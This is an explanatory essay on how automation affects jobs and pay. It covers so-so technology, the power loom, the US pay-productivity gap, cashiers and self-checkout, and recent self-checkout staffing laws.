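The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces workers, and the labour share (the part of income that goes to employees) falls. But if the machine does the task more cheaply, the product gets cheaper. People then buy more of it or spend the money they save on other things, and both create demand for workers in the remaining tasks. New tasks in which people do better than machines add to that demand. The effect on pay follows from an identity:

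average pay = output per worker × labour share

If automation reduces the labour share from 60 to 54 per cent, output per worker has to rise by 11 per cent to keep average pay the same.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technology if they displace workers but add little to productivity. Suppose a factory sells 1,000 shirts a day at £10 each. Every shirt takes ten tasks and a worker does 100 tasks a day, so the factory employs 100 people. It pays each of them £100 a day and has no other costs. A machine then takes over four of the ten tasks. A so-so machine costs 90p a task, slightly less than the £1 a worker costs, while a much better machine costs 10p. The table assumes that the factory passes the whole saving on to buyers.

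| | So-so machine | Much better machine |
|---|---|---|
| New price of a shirt | £9.60 | £6.40 |
| Workers needed, if a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by ½ per cent | 61 | 75 |
| Workers needed, if a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 2 per cent | 65 | 146 |

The factory employs more people than before only if the machine is much better and buyers respond strongly to lower prices. If they respond weakly, the much better machine still saves buyers £2,000 a day, enough to pay 20 people to make something else. The so-so machine saves them only about £200 a day.

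The factory could also keep the price at £10. It would then gain £3,600 a day from the much better machine, and if its 60 remaining workers won half of that in bargaining, each would earn £30 a day more. Half the gain from the so-so machine would give each worker only £3.33 a day more, so even a strong union can't win much from a machine that saves very little.

Kopf contrasts farm machinery with automated telephone services in *Workers should fear "so-so" innovations the most of all*. About 12 million Americans worked on farms in 1900 and just over 3 million in 1970, but tractors and combine harvesters raised output so much that other industries grew and hired people at better pay. Automated telephone menus replace operators but don't make anything much cheaper.

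Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in American industries from 1947 to 1987, the displacement of workers by automation reduced demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe automation directly but inferred displacement from falls in each industry's labour share that changes in wages and the cost of capital could not explain. Anything else that reduced the labour share, such as a weaker union or a company with more power over prices, could therefore look like automation.

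### Weavers and the power loom

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied a much older case in a 2024 paper that MIT summarises. British cotton spinning was mechanised before weaving, and cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, who worked at handlooms in their homes or in small workshops and chose their own hours. By 1813 cotton made up at least 7 per cent of the British economy, up from 1 per cent in the early 1780s. Then factories began to use power looms. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less in 1820. Their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling.

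Handloom weavers gained from mechanized spinning because cheaper yarn made their work more valuable. The power loom then took over the weaving, so they lost out and no longer benefited from the growing demand for cloth.

The timing suggests that the power loom was not the whole cause of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Edward Baines, in his 1835 history of the industry, estimated that Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, when there were some 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if each power loom did the work of three handlooms, those of 1820 could have replaced fewer than a fifth of the weavers. The number of handloom weavers began to fall only in the 1830s, long after their pay had collapsed. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, and the good wages of earlier years had drawn in many people, so there were probably too many weavers for the work even before the power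 loom spread.

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that many handloom weavers stayed in their trade because they disliked the factories' conditions and discipline. If so, they gave up at least a quarter of a factory worker's wage to keep their autonomy, which would be one of the largest compensating differentials on record. But for the first two decades of the nineteenth century, the cotton factories were too small to employ most of them, and Lancashire had no other growing industry that could. Those who moved got jobs with little autonomy in unsafe buildings.

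Weavers also had no legal right to bargain together and no vote. The historian E. P. Thompson thought that the factory system determined who gained from the machines by shifting power away from workers. Real wages across Britain were roughly flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, so the economy's growth did little for workers outside weaving either.

### Pay and productivity since 1980

American pay and productivity grew at similar rates for about thirty years after the Second World War, then diverged. Lawrence Mishel (2021) of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group partly funded by unions, calculated that output per hour rose by 62 per cent between 1979 and 2020, while the hourly pay and benefits of typical workers rose by 17.5 per cent.

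Economists disagree about how to measure this gap. Martin Feldstein (2008), in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?*, compared output per hour with the average pay and benefits of all workers, adjusting both with the same price index. Between 1970 and 2006, productivity grew by 1.9 per cent a year and pay by 1.7 per cent, leaving little gap. Mishel's "typical workers" are production and non-supervisory employees, about four fifths of the private workforce, whereas Feldstein's average includes executives and surgeons. Mishel also used consumer prices, which have risen faster than the prices of what businesses produce, partly because computers and other equipment have become much cheaper. Consumer prices are the better guide to how well a cashier lives, since she buys food and housing rather than machine tools, but her employer compares her pay with the price of what it sells.

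Feldstein's calculation is therefore compatible with Mishel's complaint. Average pay had nearly kept up with productivity by 2006, but people near the top received a much larger share of it. Since then, average pay has fallen behind as well.

In *Productivity and Pay* (2017), Lawrence Summers, who co-wrote the Ford study, and Anna Stansbury tested whether pay still grew faster in the years when productivity did. They found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average pay, and with 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and non-supervisory workers. This suggests that productivity growth still raises pay but that something else has been holding pay down. The finding doesn't rule out automation as the cause, since automation can raise productivity while lowering the labour share.

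The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming. Pay here includes benefits and is the hourly average for everyone who works in these businesses, adjusted for consumer prices.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in real hourly pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
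| 2025 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Over the three full years, output per hour rose by 7.7 per cent and pay by 3.7 per cent. The labour share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau will revise these preliminary figures on 8 December.

Since 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, the same as its average since 1947. Unusually slow growth therefore does not explain the recent gap between pay and productivity, as it might if most new technology were so-so. The labour share is also a flawed measure of how much owners gain, because it is a share of output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Computers wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so some of the fall in the labour share reflects this cost rather than money that reached owners.

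### How much of this is automation?

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the increase in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. Wages fell behind those of other groups where workers had specialised in routine tasks in industries where machines were taking over those tasks.

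That figure covers only differences between groups, so it cannot explain why graduates of the same age and sex came to earn very different amounts, or why the highest incomes rose so fast. It also depends on the same inference from industries' labour shares, but Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether rising mark-ups and declining unions could account for the result and concluded that they could not.

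Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld's *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011) attributes about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men between 1973 and 2007, and a fifth among women, to the decline of unions. This need not conflict with the estimate for automation, even if the two add up to nearly all of the increase or more. Companies can automate more easily where unions are weak, and unions lose members when machines replace workers, so the same fall in wages can be counted in both estimates.

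Studies of particular companies come closer to measuring what happens to existing workers. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues followed Dutch workers whose employers suddenly spent much more than usual on automation between 2000 and 2016, and compared them with workers at companies that made similar investments later. Workers at the automating companies became more likely to leave, and over five years they lost an average of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings. The wages of those who had work hardly changed. The loss came from time without a job, fell more heavily on older workers, and was only partly covered by benefits. The average loss was moderate, but it combines many workers who lost nothing with a few who lost a great deal.

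*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified 598 French manufacturers, out of about 55,000, that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These companies became more productive and employed more people, though a smaller share of their income went to labour. Their competitors shrank, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. A union at a company with robots might therefore have reported that automation had created jobs, and managers there may be right that none of their own staff lost work to the machines, because the job losses were at rival companies.

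### Cashiers' numbers and pay

American cashiers are a useful test because their employers have been installing self-checkout machines for 25 years. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001), the same survey for May 2003, May 2016 and May 2020, and the Bureau's handbook page *Cashiers* for 2025. The last column shows the median wage adjusted for consumer prices.

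| Year | Cashiers | Median hourly pay | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.34 million | $6.95 | about $13.00 |
| 2003 | 3.46 million | $7.58 | about $13.30 |
| 2016 | 3.54 million | $9.70 | about $13.00 |
| 2020 | 3.33 million | $12.03 | about $15.00 |
| 2025 | 3.11 million | $15.81 | $15.81 |

(The Bureau counts cashiers differently in its handbook, so the fall from 2020 to 2025 is approximate.)

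Moradi and colleagues report that the share of American supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6 per cent in 1999 to 38 per cent in 2003, but that the number of cashiers rose too. Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, found no lasting fall in supermarket employment during the 2000s that he could attribute to the machines. He interviewed fifteen managers at a chain in the north-eastern United States and the president of the local union. The managers said they could not find enough staff. One blamed the union contract's starting wage of $6.60 an hour, because Burger King and McDonald's paid nine or ten dollars and provided a free meal. Andrews thought the contract's terms on the use of technology might be the most important limit on the machines. The union may therefore have protected its members' jobs even though it had secured poor starting pay.

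Managers have reason to deny that machines eliminate jobs, and steady employment doesn't show how many cashiers the shops would have hired without the machines. But a large early loss of jobs would be hard to miss in the national figures, and none appears there. The decline came later, and the Bureau expects the number of cashiers to fall by another 200,600 by 2035, the largest loss in its list of *Occupations with the largest job declines*. It attributes the fall to self-checkout and online shopping. It also expects about 521,300 openings a year, as cashiers move to other work or retire. Since the expected loss is only about 20,000 jobs a year, shops can cut that many without dismissing anyone, and most of the people who lose out will be those the shops would otherwise have hired.

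Cashiers' real pay did not rise between 2000 and 2016, while output per hour in the economy grew by about a third. Their pay then rose by about a fifth over the next nine years. FRED's *Employed full time*, which draws on a separate survey of households, shows a similar pattern. The weekly earnings of full-time cashiers rose after inflation by about 2 per cent in the first period and by 15 per cent in the second.

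Self-checkout spread in both periods, so it can't explain the difference. Many states and cities raised their minimum wages in the second period, and after the pandemic employers competed hard for low-paid staff. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that this competition raised pay most for young workers without degrees, who were also moving more often to better-paid jobs. Many cashiers are in this group. They gained because they could leave, much as Ford workers could in 1913, not because their employers had become more productive.

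### Did shoppers get the savings?

Shoppers may also have gained, and the best evidence comes from an older checkout machine, the barcode scanner, which American supermarkets began to install in the 1970s. The economist Emek Basker estimated that early scanners raised a store's output per worker by about 4.5 per cent and, in a later paper, that they reduced grocery prices by about 1.4 per cent. Wages are only about a tenth of a supermarket's sales, so the labour saved would have paid for a price cut of roughly half a per cent. The rest must have come from other savings, such as no longer sticking a price on every tin, or from error in the estimates. Either way, shoppers seem to have received a good part of the gain.

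There seems to be no comparable study of self-checkout, but a rough calculation suggests that shops may have little gain to pass on. If a grocery cashier on the median wage of $16.45 an hour rings up $1,000 of goods in that hour, her wage costs 1.6 per cent of sales. A shop that moves half its sales to self-checkout, with one attendant replacing every three cashiers, then saves about 0.55 per cent of its total sales. By ECR Retail Loss's earlier estimate, the same shift raises losses from theft and error by at least 0.5 per cent of sales. Counting staff benefits would raise the saving and counting the price of the machines would reduce it, but the net gain is much smaller than the wages the shop no longer pays. This supports Moradi and colleagues' description of self-checkout as a so-so technology.

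The calculation leaves out the unpaid time that customers spend scanning.

### Laws on self-checkout staffing

Unions that could not win much from the machines through pay have turned to staffing. In August 2025 the city council of Long Beach, California, passed the first American law of this kind, which took effect on 21 September, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation* lists its main terms:

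- one employee for every three self-checkout machines;
- at least one staffed checkout open whenever the machines are running;
- no more than 15 items per customer at the machines;
- no goods at the machines that require proof of age or that the shop keeps locked up.

The council gave theft as its reason for the law. A memo by the City of Long Beach (2025) cites a survey of 93 retailers in which self-checkout accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of all losses. But a local branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers, the main grocery union, sponsored the law, and its political director complained that one employee sometimes had to watch five or six machines. The California Grocers Association replied that most shops tell staff not to confront thieves, and that the rules could make food more expensive.

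Within about a month, at least four grocery stores belonging to the Albertsons group had closed their self-checkouts. Nearly a year later the city asked managers and company representatives at 13 affected stores what had happened. Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee* that ten of the 13 had closed their self-checkouts completely and the others had restricted them. Several managers said there were now more staff around the checkouts and longer queues, and some companies said the law made them warier of opening new shops in the city. Union representatives said the law had lightened their members' workload and made shops safer.

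Most of the shops closed the machines rather than pay for one attendant per three machines. This suggests that much of the labour saving had depended on thin staffing, which shop workers complain about. But the law also limited what customers could buy at the machines and allowed people to sue over violations, which may have bothered the companies as much as the wages did. The city's memo only summarises the answers, with no figures on hours, pay, prices or theft, so nobody can yet say whether cashiers in Long Beach earn more than they would have without the law.

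Other places have copied the idea without waiting for such figures. Costa Mesa's ordinance took effect in April 2026, and the council will review it in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*. Rhode Island passed the first statewide law in June 2026. It requires one staffed checkout for every three machines in use, except before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m., and forbids shops to give the person watching the machines any other duties. One of its sponsors openly called it "a jobs issue" (Rhode Island Legislature, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Littler. Hughes (2026), in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*, reports that a San Francisco supervisor proposed a similar ratio for the city in October 2026.

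Long Beach's ratio is based on the number of people watching the machines, so it mainly protects attendants from having too many machines to watch. Rhode Island's is based on the number of staffed checkouts, which mainly protects cashiers' jobs and gives customers a choice of checkout.

### Bargaining power, new tasks and cheaper products

Demand for the cheaper product explains the number of jobs better than it explains pay. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, points out that machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but the number of American weavers grew because people bought much more cloth. Once people had enough cloth, further automation cut jobs. The Model T's falling price had a similar effect on jobs at Ford. But handloom weavers' pay collapsed while British cotton sales were booming, so demand helps only the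 workers who are still needed once the machine is in use. It helps cashiers least, since few people would buy much more food if groceries became half a per cent cheaper.

New tasks matter most to the people whom a machine has replaced. Lancashire's weavers found few in the 1810s, when far fewer people worked even in repairing power looms than had worked in weaving. Displaced American farm workers found many in manufacturing. But new tasks aren't always well paid. Schneider and Vipond cite research by Autor and colleagues that found many of the new jobs of recent decades have low pay and poor conditions. Watching self-checkout machines is also a new task, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists it among cashiers' duties.

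Bargaining power best fits the changes in pay. General Motors' workers shared in the gains when they could halt production at a very profitable company, and handloom weavers did not when they could neither strike legally nor easily find other work. Cashiers' pay stood still for sixteen years and then rose when employers ran short of staff. But the explanation is circular if a raise is the only evidence that workers had bargaining power, so testing it requires a separate measure, such as union membership or the number of vacancies. Workers also need gains to bargain over, and the car workers' union gave up its raises in 1982 even though it was well organised.

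A pay contract protects workers only while they have the job. The Dutch workers whose employers automated lost income mainly through time out of work, so a better annual raise would not have helped them. Staffing rules address that problem more directly, but they don't make a so-so machine more valuable. In Long Beach, most shops that had to choose between paying for more attendants and giving up their machines did the latter.
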